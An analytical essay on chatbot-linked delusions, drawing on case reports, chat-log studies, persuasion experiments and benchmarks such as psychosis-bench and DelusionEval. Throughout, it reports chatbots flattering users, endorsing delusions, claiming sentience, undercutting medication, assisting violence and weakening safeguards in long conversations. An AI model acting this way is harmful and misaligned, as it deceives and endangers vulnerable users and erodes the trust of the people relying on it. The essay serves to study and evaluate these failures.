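Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built the return of doubt into a more formal model. They write *H* for the log-odds of the delusional view against the realistic one, and its rate of change as

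d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − Θ(*H*).

The term Θ(*H*) is the user's tendency to drift back to his usual opinion when the chatbot isn't influencing him. The term *aH* is the feedback, which grows with his conviction, whereas in the illustration every reply adds the same amount. The strength of the feedback, *a*, is the chatbot's tendency to echo him multiplied by his liking for flattery, so if either is zero there is no feedback.

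For a user with no leaning either way, Θ(*H*) equals 2*r* sinh *H*, where *r* is how readily he changes his mind in either direction on his own. When *H* is small, this is close to 2*rH*. As long as *a* is less than 2*r*, the drift back is stronger and he returns to being undecided. Once *a* exceeds 2*r*, the slightest leaning grows until he is firmly on one side. That could be the realistic side, since the feedback strengthens whichever view he already favours. Ghosh and colleagues also found that strong, genuine evidence from outside could bring a user back from the delusional side, which fits the importance of trusted outsiders in the history of cults.

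The equation assumes that doubt returns when the user is away from the chatbot. That may be true of someone who half believes an idea. A person with a fixed delusion might keep nearly all of the gain in conviction overnight, and if he lies awake rehearsing the idea, he could be more convinced in the morning than when he stopped typing.

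## What the clinical cases and chat logs show

Many people in the published cases were losing sleep, taking drugs or already unwell during their long conversations with a chatbot, so it is hard to tell what the chatbot's endurance added. Three cases offer enough detail to try. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old patient in San Francisco who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter whose friends also believed in his mathematics. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Anthony Tan, who had founded a technology company and written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, describes his own breakdown.

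| | Ms. A | Allan Brooks | Anthony Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with ChatGPT | A whole night before admission; total unknown | About 300 hours in three weeks | One to two hours a day for months |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit from being on call, then a sleepless night | Fitful | None for a few days |
| Earlier illness | Depression, anxiety and ADHD, but no psychosis | None known | One similar, milder breakdown |
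| Drugs | A prescribed stimulant and an antidepressant | Cannabis and tobacco | One cannabis edible |
| Friends and relatives | No record | Keen friends, a worried brother | Supportive friends who knew little |
| What ended it | Hospital, antipsychotics, sleep | Experts' silence, then another chatbot | Hospital, medication, sleep |

### A night spent looking for a brother

Ms. A worked in medicine and knew how language models work, but she had never used a chatbot. After losing sleep on call, she began using GPT-4o for everyday tasks and to look for an AI version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She thought he might have left one for her to find.

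In one case, a woman stayed up another night talking to ChatGPT. At first it warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. She gave it more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It then listed traces he had left online and told her that she could build an AI that sounded like him. As she became surer, it told her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast, and believed that ChatGPT was testing her.

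Ms. A's case fits the fatigue claim best of the three. She got a sensible answer and kept asking until she got a different one. A friend might also have given in, as Coyne's volunteers did when they offered reassurance they didn't believe, but the friend would probably have grown tired and ended the conversation first.

In hospital, doctors stopped the stimulant and tried several antipsychotics, and the delusions cleared within a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist later stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Ms. A went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. Three months later, after sleeping little because of air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother and was hospitalized for three days.

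Pierre and colleagues concluded from her chat logs that ChatGPT had helped form her first delusions, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might. They were less sure about its role in the second episode, because those delusions arose largely without its encouragement. By then the app had moved her to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

### Allan Brooks and his two chatbots

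Brooks's belief began with flattery, well before a human listener would have tired. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, he asked ChatGPT about the number. According to Milton, 36 messages later it told him that he had "pierced the veil". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91 percent.

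Endurance may have mattered later. Fortune (2025) reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, an average of about 14 hours a day over three weeks. Milton says Brooks was spending more than 10 hours a day on it. Reading a million words takes roughly 70 hours, so much of the remaining time probably went on typing, waiting for replies and doing other things with the chat open. Brooks was barely eating, and he began smoking cannabis compulsively to calm his nerves. ChatGPT guided him through cannabis-assisted meditation.

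His friends didn't tire of the subject. He sent screenshots to four of them on the first night, and they were enthusiastic. His best friend told *The New York Times* that he stayed interested because there was something new every day. ChatGPT supplied most of the new ideas, including a levitation machine and a force-field vest. A chatbot can therefore weaken listener fatigue in people who never use it, by giving the believer new things to tell them.

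Brooks's older brother suspected mania and told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which wrote him a long message arguing that he wasn't deluded and offered to help him write a simpler version of the theory for his brother. By then Brooks trusted the chatbot more than his brother, and he started playing the theory down in front of him. He also dodged his colleagues' questions. So the delusion continued even though at least one person who knew him well was alarmed and told him he was wrong.

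Several news reports credit Google's Gemini with ending Brooks's belief. They are broadly right, but he had also consulted Gemini about a week earlier. He had described his theory in leading terms, and Gemini had replied that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory was viable. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked more neutrally how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that he was right close to zero. He spent the next half-hour passing arguments between Gemini and ChatGPT, until he accepted that ChatGPT had made the results up.

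Gemini hadn't seen the earlier conversation either time, so this can't be the whole explanation, though it may have helped. When Kashmir Hill and a colleague gave Gemini a few messages from the middle of the exchange, it encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. He probably needed both a new conversation and a neutral question.

Brooks had also changed between the two attempts. He had written to security agencies and then to astronomers, and almost nobody had answered. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this silence first made him doubt. ChatGPT had told him that a security agency was probably watching him, which made the officials' silence seem sinister. But he had also told dozens of junior researchers that he had a message from aliens, and he couldn't see why they would all ignore it. Ms. Tennant, the Scottish schoolteacher, met polite officials for years without changing her mind. Perhaps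 silence affected Brooks more because he still wanted to know whether he was wrong. The experts had never started listening to him, though, so their silence wasn't a case of listener fatigue.

### Anthony Tan's nightly talks

Tan wanted to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values, by writing a moral theory that people and machines could share. From September 2024 he worked on it with ChatGPT and came to look forward to their discussions every night.

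Most friends could have spared the hour or two that Tan's sessions took in an evening. But he needed a partner that would still discuss the same theory in December, and a human would more likely have stopped out of boredom than lack of sleep. His friends never had the chance to get bored, because he wanted to perfect the theory before he showed it to anyone. They were supportive of what little they heard, which gave them hardly anything to disagree with.

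By December he had started to wonder whether the people around him were real. He had exams coming up and hadn't slept for days, so he took the cannabis edible to help him sleep. One evening he sent his friends strange, paranoid messages. Several of them phoned him, and his roommate and another friend persuaded him to go to hospital. They seem to have acted quickly once they could see that something was wrong.

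His delusions grew worse in hospital. He thought that Chinese agents were controlling his parents, that another patient was Donald Trump, and that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill Trump. He later heard that he hadn't slept for two weeks. He went home within a week of starting to sleep again. He doesn't know whether exhaustion or medication made the difference.

Tan doesn't mention using ChatGPT on the ward. If he had no access to it there, separation from it had no quick effect on him, whereas Eugène G.'s hallucinations stopped as soon as the asylum separated him from his wife. ChatGPT may have helped start Tan's illness, but the illness apparently continued without it.

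Joe Alary, another Ontario man in Milton's article, also went to hospital without losing his belief. He thought he and his chatbot were close to a unified theory of physics. His therapist thought he sounded manic and called the police, and doctors prescribed mood stabilisers. He refused them after the chatbot endorsed his doubts about the drugs. He lost the belief later, when programmers he had hired looked at his work and found only meaningless scraps of code. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's chatbot also contradicted medical advice. A chatbot can therefore interfere with treatment even after someone worried about the user has got them help.

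### What nineteen users' logs contain

Single cases can't show how such conversations usually go. The largest direct record is the set of chat logs that Moore, Mehta and colleagues collected for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). It contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. That was too much to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label the messages with 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient".

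More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure, and more than 45 percent of all messages showed signs of delusion. These percentages may be too high, because human raters who checked a sample of the model's labels agreed with only about two thirds of them.

The median conversation had 14 messages, but a few very long ones, the longest with 5,067 messages, raised the mean to about 82. Most of the messages were in the longer half of the conversations, since the shorter half contained at most about 33,000, or 9 percent of the total. But the messages were also spread over many separate conversations. The most active user exchanged 121,415 messages with ChatGPT in 984 conversations over 583 days, or about 208 messages a day, counting both sides.

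A conversation in these logs is a thread in the app, which a user can leave at night and resume the next morning, so a long one doesn't prove that the user stayed up late. The logs look more like Tan's months of evenings than Ms. A's single night. Twelve of the 14 users who shared more than one conversation had their longest in the first half of their history, so there is no sign that conversations grew longer as the spirals went on.

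### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues also looked for messages that tended to come before a long continuation. For each code, they fitted a regression of this form:

log(*R*) = β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂*F* + error.

*R* is the number of messages left in the conversation. *C* is 1 if the current message carries the code and 0 if it doesn't. *F* is the fraction of the conversation already over, so the equation compares messages at similar points. Because the outcome is a logarithm, *e* to the power β₁ is the ratio of the typical remaining length with the code to the typical remaining length without it.

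After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations typically continued for more than twice as many messages as they did after an ordinary message. They also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that his ideas had great significance.

Romance may keep people talking, but the ratio doesn't establish that, because the researchers needed a conversation's total length to calculate *F*. Halfway through a conversation of 100 messages, 50 remain, and halfway through one of 200, 100 remain, so comparing messages at the same fraction comes close to comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The ratio would be about 2 if romantic messages were scattered evenly through conversations that were twice as long for some other reason, such as the user's loneliness.

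Differences between users could produce the same result. The regression accounts for these differences in its margins of error but doesn't remove them from the estimate. Two of the 19 users supplied 48 percent of the messages, and if either was both unusually romantic and unusually talkative, the ratio would rise even if romance had no effect on anyone. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance and claims of sentience may cause excessive use or result from it.

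The study also has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others came through a survey about harm or referrals from journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. The case reports on shared delusions have a similar gap, because they leave out the relatives who never came to believe.

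The logs show that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a frightened friend. Participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of those cases. When participants expressed thoughts of violence towards others, which they did in 82 messages, the chatbot discouraged violence 16.7 percent of the time and encouraged or assisted it 33.3 percent of the time. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. A handful of users wrote most of these messages, so the percentages don't reliably show what chatbots do in general. Even at its best, though, a chatbot could only urge the user to seek help, whereas Tan's roommate could go with him to the hospital.

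### How common the cases are

Larger collections of cases give some idea of scale, though each is limited by how its cases were collected. Hamilton Morrin and his team at King's College London analysed 17 cases from the press. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that they found clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that a long-term illness such as schizophrenia would usually involve. But journalists can miss symptoms that a psychiatrist would ask about. Futurism reports that the Human Line Project has received 350 cases, but people submit those themselves.

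Medical records are a better source. Østergaard, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen searched Danish psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the search covered thousands of records and that the harms included self-harm and eating disorders as well as false beliefs. So only some of the 38 patients are cases of delusion. The true number may well be higher, because the search could find a patient only if somebody had mentioned chatbots in the notes.

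The study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center is the most useful, because it includes patients with psychosis who used AI without apparent harm. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". The search produced 73 patients with psychosis, whom three raters sorted into groups:

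- 28 had AI psychosis, in the raters' judgement.
- 17 had used AI in a neutral way.
- 28 had delusions about AI but no record of talking to one.

The researchers judged AI psychosis to be real but infrequent. Of the 28 patients who had it, 17 (61 percent) were in their first episode of psychosis, a significantly larger share than in either other group.

This could mean that chatbots trigger a first episode in vulnerable people, or that people use chatbots to make sense of strange new experiences, which they do mostly in a first episode. People in a first episode also tend to be young, and young people may use chatbots more. In 18 of the 28 cases, the raters leaned towards the second explanation, classing the AI as an "amplifier" that reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had.

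Most of the 28 cases entered the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that Ms. A and many of Moore's participants used. GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, so the timing fits the idea that a chatbot's agreement causes the harm. But many more people also started using chatbots in those years, and psychiatrists began reading about AI psychosis and may have asked more patients about it.

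### Sleep loss as a separate route

A chatbot that never tires could do harm simply by keeping the user awake, even if its replies weren't sycophantic. A chatbot that spent all night telling Ms. A that her brother was gone might have been nearly as bad for her as one that agreed with her.

Sleep loss can produce psychotic symptoms. Healthy volunteers who stay awake for two or three days often begin to see things that aren't there, and some become deluded. When psychiatrists kept people with bipolar depression awake for a night as a treatment, it triggered mania in a small minority. In a trial with thousands of British students, Daniel Freeman and colleagues at Oxford found that treating insomnia also slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations. Because the trial assigned the treatment at random, this is good evidence that insomnia helps cause these symptoms.

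It is harder to show that sleep loss caused the chatbot cases, because mania also keeps people awake. A person who chats until dawn may be sleepless because of the chatbot, or may be chatting because he is already manic and can't sleep. Ms. A is the clearest example of sleep loss coming first. She lost sleep because of her job before the first episode and because of travel before the second. Pierre and colleagues thought she might have had a manic psychosis "fueled by lack of sleep". She then spent a night chatting when she badly needed rest, although in her state she might have lain awake anyway.

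Other reports don't establish the order of events. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl in London who hadn't slept for a week, thought she had special powers and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. In some, the chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold, a slight fever and spells of confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through a spiral. Some said it had disrupted their lives, and mentioned sleep deprivation along with lost money and strained relationships, so the sleep deprivation could be a result of the spiral as easily as a cause.

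Lost sleep explains Brooks's case less well. ChatGPT was praising his ideas on the first evening, before he had missed any sleep over them. He also gave up the belief after an argument between two chatbots, while he was presumably still exhausted.

Researchers could probably use existing data to find out whether users began chatting through the night before or after their first delusional messages. Moore and colleagues had dated logs from eleven users, and the message times would show the order.

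### When the illness comes first

Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom of mania. A manic person talks more than usual, has grand ideas and sleeps little, and at four in the morning a chatbot may be all there is to talk to. In that case, a very long chat log would be a record of the illness, and limiting chatbot use would do little to prevent the next episode.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and put him on an antipsychotic before his chatbot use became a problem. Six weeks into treatment, he had improved only a little. He had started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, and his parents reported that he was growing secretive. The chatbot can't have caused a psychosis he already had, but it may have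 made him harder to treat.

The content of a delusion is weak evidence about its cause. Tan says his own delusions, about simulated worlds and conscious objects, came from his conversations with ChatGPT. But he also quotes Keith Sakata, a California psychiatrist who has seen twelve AI-related breakdowns and calls prolonged AI use a trigger, not a cause. Sakata notes that people with psychosis thought the CIA was watching them in the 1950s, and that the television was sending them secret messages in the 1990s. A person who is becoming psychotic will probably build the delusion out of whatever occupies him at the time.

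The main argument on the other side is that some users had no psychiatric history. Jutla and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother of two, with no previous psychiatric problems, who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice and came to believe that her true partner was a "guardian" from another plane of reality. But a first episode of psychosis always occurs in someone with no history of psychosis. Pierre and colleagues also warn that press accounts may miss milder problems that a careful clinical history would find.

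Brooks is harder to explain as a case of emerging illness. A Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation for *The New York Times* saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically deluded. The way it ended favours the therapist, since losing an argument doesn't usually end a manic episode in an afternoon. If Brooks changed his mind when he saw good evidence, his belief also wasn't a delusion in the strict sense. The chatbot most plausibly created the belief in his case, but his is also the case where psychosis is most doubtful. Ms. A and Tan were plainly psychotic, but each had several other possible causes.

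Illness and chatbot use could also reinforce each other. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist and one of Moore's co-authors, told Scientific American that AI "can spark the downward spiral" but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. On this view, if two people were equally vulnerable, the one who used a chatbot might fall ill sooner or more severely.

Ms. A's two episodes come closest to a comparison. Both times she was short of sleep, was taking a stimulant and had been talking at length to a tireless chatbot. The first chatbot encouraged her belief and the second mostly didn't, but she became deluded both times. The chatbot's agreement therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for the second episode. Lost sleep, the stimulant and long conversations with a tireless chatbot all remain possible causes. The comparison is imperfect because she already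 had the idea about her brother when she opened the second chatbot, and she may have needed much less encouragement to believe it again.

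## Is it endurance or agreement? Experiments that separate the two

We can't tell from Ms. A's two episodes whether a chatbot's endurance or its agreement does the harm, because she was one patient and was short of sleep both times. To find out, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. So far they have mostly varied agreement, because they can do that by giving the same chatbot different instructions.

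### Tireless partners that disagree

If endless replies did harm by themselves, a chatbot that argues against a false belief should do little good, because it is just as tireless as one that supports the belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested such a chatbot on people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence chosen for their version of it. A control group talked to a chatbot about something else.

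Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, so someone who started at 80 would typically have ended near 64. The drop was still there two months later. It occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found that their analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The effect is still about 20 percent and still present after two months. Brendan Nyhan, who worked on the Facebook experiment, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper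 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

Overlapping teams have tried the method on other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 believers in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a trial with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, when a chatbot had much less evidence to draw on. The believers in that trial had a five-turn conversation.

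In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A chatbot that addressed each person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The strongest deniers changed most, though they also started with the most confidence to lose.

That comparison may help explain why Allan Brooks's brother had so little success telling him to snap out of it. The brother was right, but he didn't answer the mathematics. A friend who wanted to answer it would have to know the subject and stay patient, and Cameron and colleagues found that people avoid empathy more when they think they are only average at it. A chatbot doesn't get discouraged when a believer won't change his mind, so its tirelessness is probably an advantage here.

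It is less clear which part of the debunking conversation produces the effect. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation, and the effect remained in most of them.

These trials required little endurance, though, because the conversations lasted only three to five rounds. A well-informed friend could have kept going that long. The trials show that a partner isn't harmful merely because it could go on forever, but not what three hundred rounds of disagreement would do.

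People who believe conspiracy theories also aren't usually deluded. Journalists and courts have examined the 2020 election in detail, so a chatbot has plenty of evidence to offer, but nobody has published a rebuttal of the idea that a particular man's neighbours are whispering about him. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas the man with the physics formula, at home, can close a chatbot that disagrees with him and open one that doesn't.

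### The same chatbot arguing for and against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. On average, belief moved substantially in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Both versions were tireless, so endurance can't explain why beliefs moved in opposite directions.

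The people whose chatbot promoted the theory also found it more informative and collaborative, and they trusted AI more afterward. If this also happens outside experiments, users will be more willing to return to a chatbot that misled them than to one that corrected them.

Other results were more encouraging. People were more likely to change their minds substantially when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. When it had argued for one, a later correction could reverse the effect. The chatbots were much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories once the researchers told them to give only accurate information, and GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote them.

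This is strong evidence that content matters, at least for people who haven't made up their minds. But the researchers compared two arguments, not a short conversation with a long one. Their chatbot was also assigned a position to argue for. A sycophantic chatbot instead adopts the user's position, which may be less persuasive to people who are undecided but more welcome to people who already hold a firm view.

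### Agreement and the next talk with a friend

Myra Cheng and colleagues measured ordinary agreement in a 2026 paper in *Science* and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

Suppose the man with the formula has quarrelled with his sister about it, and asks a chatbot which of them was being unreasonable. If it takes his side, even without mentioning physics, he may not ring her to make up, and would then lose the person most likely to question the formula.

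*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how agreement affects close relationships more generally. Its five studies, with 3,075 people, used one model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views. The neutral version presented several perspectives, and a second step removed any remaining praise. Both had the same instructions on tone and style, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of agreement.

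In one study, 592 people described a personal problem and named a friend, partner or relative they would normally take it to. They discussed the problem with one of the two chatbots and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

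The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, and both differences here are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would expect more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. For the feeling of having talked enough, the figure is about 57 percent.

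Another study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family, but they didn't spend measurably less time with other people.

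Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, even though the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation. In the last study, 500 people briefly tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

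These findings suggest that a false belief can also go unchecked because the believer doesn't call his friend. She is rested and willing to talk, but he feels that he has already discussed the matter, and explaining it to her seems like hard work. In the original claim, fatigue reduces *L*, the time after which the listener would stop. Here, a satisfying talk with a chatbot may reduce the believer's own limit, *B*, for the conversation with his friend, perhaps to zero.

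This effect appeared after one ordinary conversation, so it doesn't require a very long one. Endurance could still matter, because the chatbot is available every time the man might otherwise have phoned someone. Isolating him also doesn't require a long effort. Anthony Tan had supportive friends but told them hardly anything about his theory.

The evidence for this route is thin, however. Participants reported what they expected from a confidant, but the researchers didn't observe whether they avoided the conversation. The finding on time spent with others counts against any general withdrawal, but people may still have brought up fewer of their problems while they were together. The effects were also no larger among people with weak social networks, who would presumably be most at risk.

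The choice test also implies that agreement and endurance are hard to separate outside a laboratory. If people prefer to continue with the chatbot that agrees with them, agreement will tend to make conversations longer. A chatbot that disagrees may therefore rarely have long conversations, even though it never tires.

### Does a long conversation change the chatbot?

Ibrahim and colleagues capped every conversation in the three-week study at 20 turns. A chatbot that begins by disagreeing may stop doing so in a much longer conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Endurance would then do harm indirectly, by giving the chatbot time to become less safe.

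The first tests were too short to separate endurance from agreement. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The imaginary user starts out lonely or curious, develops a delusion, and ends by asking for help to act on it. The researchers gave the scripts to eight models and had another model score the replies. The average score was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The chatbots suggested outside help in 37 percent of the turns that called for it, and never suggested it in 51 of the 128 conversations.

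Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, with 1.34. The models were more likely to go along with a user who hinted at a delusion than with one who stated it outright. The user grew more deluded with every turn, so a worse reply near the end could be due to either the length of the conversation or its content.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how the length of a conversation affects chatbots' answers. One researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. GPT-5 went along with the belief, took the name Anima and claimed to be becoming conscious. The researchers then put the same alarming questions to five other models. Each model answered with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. When the earlier conversation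 was included, the researchers presented Anima's replies as the model's own. Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging it or suggesting help.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
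| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less safety |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More safety |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | More safety, slightly less risk |

GPT-4o changed most clearly for the worse. Its risk score was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but with the full history it answered as Anima and claimed to be an emergent mind. Grok had little room to get worse. Even with no history, it told a user who wanted to cut off his family how to block their messages and change his phone number.

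The two safer models seem to have treated the history as evidence that Lee was unwell. They often referred to the established relationship and acknowledged responsibility for the earlier replies, so that Lee wouldn't feel betrayed when their responses changed. A good friend might do the same after realising she had humoured someone for too long.

This is good evidence that a long history doesn't have to make a chatbot worse. It is weaker evidence about length itself, because the later turns were also the most delusional. To separate the effect of length from that of delusional content, Nicholls and colleagues would have needed a third history, with 116 turns about cooking or football. They also used only one invented conversation and usually took a single answer to each question. The 116 turns were about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 22,000 words, while Brooks's exchange was more than a million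 words.

### Replaying real spirals

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used messages from real users instead of an invented one. They took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They stopped each conversation after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Each test used the original transcript, so the new model's earlier replies never altered the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm.

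They tested 16 models. This selection shows how often each one endorsed a delusion in the conversations chosen for that behaviour, and how often it discouraged self-harm in those chosen for that one:

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
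| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |

The drop from the first row exaggerates the progress. Moore and colleagues deliberately picked conversations in which the original chatbot, usually a version of GPT-4o, had behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. Some of that difference is expected after selecting the worst examples, and some may come from features of the ChatGPT app that the replay left out, such as memory of other conversations.

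GPT-5.4 did much better than even the rerun of GPT-4o. But newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both endorsed delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4 also had other kinds of lapses, such as claiming or implying that it was sentient in 13.9 percent of the replies tested for this.

Moore and colleagues then tested the effect of conversation length, using only GPT-5.4. They added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each excerpt. For every 100 messages added, delusional replies, which include claims of sentience as well as endorsements of delusions, rose by about 4 percentage points. Expressions of friendship, romance or a special bond rose by about 6 points, and attempts to discourage harm fell by about 4. With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent.

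These estimates adjust for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 wasn't simply copying more bad examples. In longer conversations, the model showed more affection, made more false claims and offered less protection. But there was no detectable change in the sycophancy codes, which cover behaviour such as praise and dismissing contrary evidence.

Moore and colleagues didn't test whether other models follow the same pattern. The earlier replies also came from other chatbots, and GPT-5.4 might have steered the conversation elsewhere long before the 350th message. The longest conversation in the original logs had 5,067 messages, much longer than any history they tested.

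GPT-5.2 became safer with a longer history, while GPT-5.4 became less safe. This may be because the models differ, but the histories differed too. Lee's conversation built up to an unmistakable crisis, and each added part made his illness easier to recognise. The extra messages in *DelusionEval* came before a stretch that was already worrying. They may have contained a lot of ordinary chat and affection, which would give a model less evidence of the danger and more cues about what kind of companion to be.

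### A month of messages

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots notice a slower decline. They wrote 30 messages from an imaginary user, one for each day of a month, and sent them in the same order to 15 models. The user is stressed, isolated and sleeping badly. He begins by asking whether companies track his data, and by the twelfth day he suspects that algorithms have shaped his coworkers' opinions. Four psychology students judged when each chatbot began to treat the conversation as a possible mental health problem.

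Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 by day 6. GPT-5.1 took one or two weeks, depending on the version. GPT-4o took until day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

Claude Sonnet 4 had been the best of the eight models in psychosis-bench, where the user reached his delusion within a few turns. A high score on a short test is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will decline slowly over a longer conversation. The decline may be due more to the script's subtlety than to its length, since each of the 30 messages is only slightly stranger than the one before. Sterna and colleagues also ran only one conversation with each model, so another script might have produced a different ranking.

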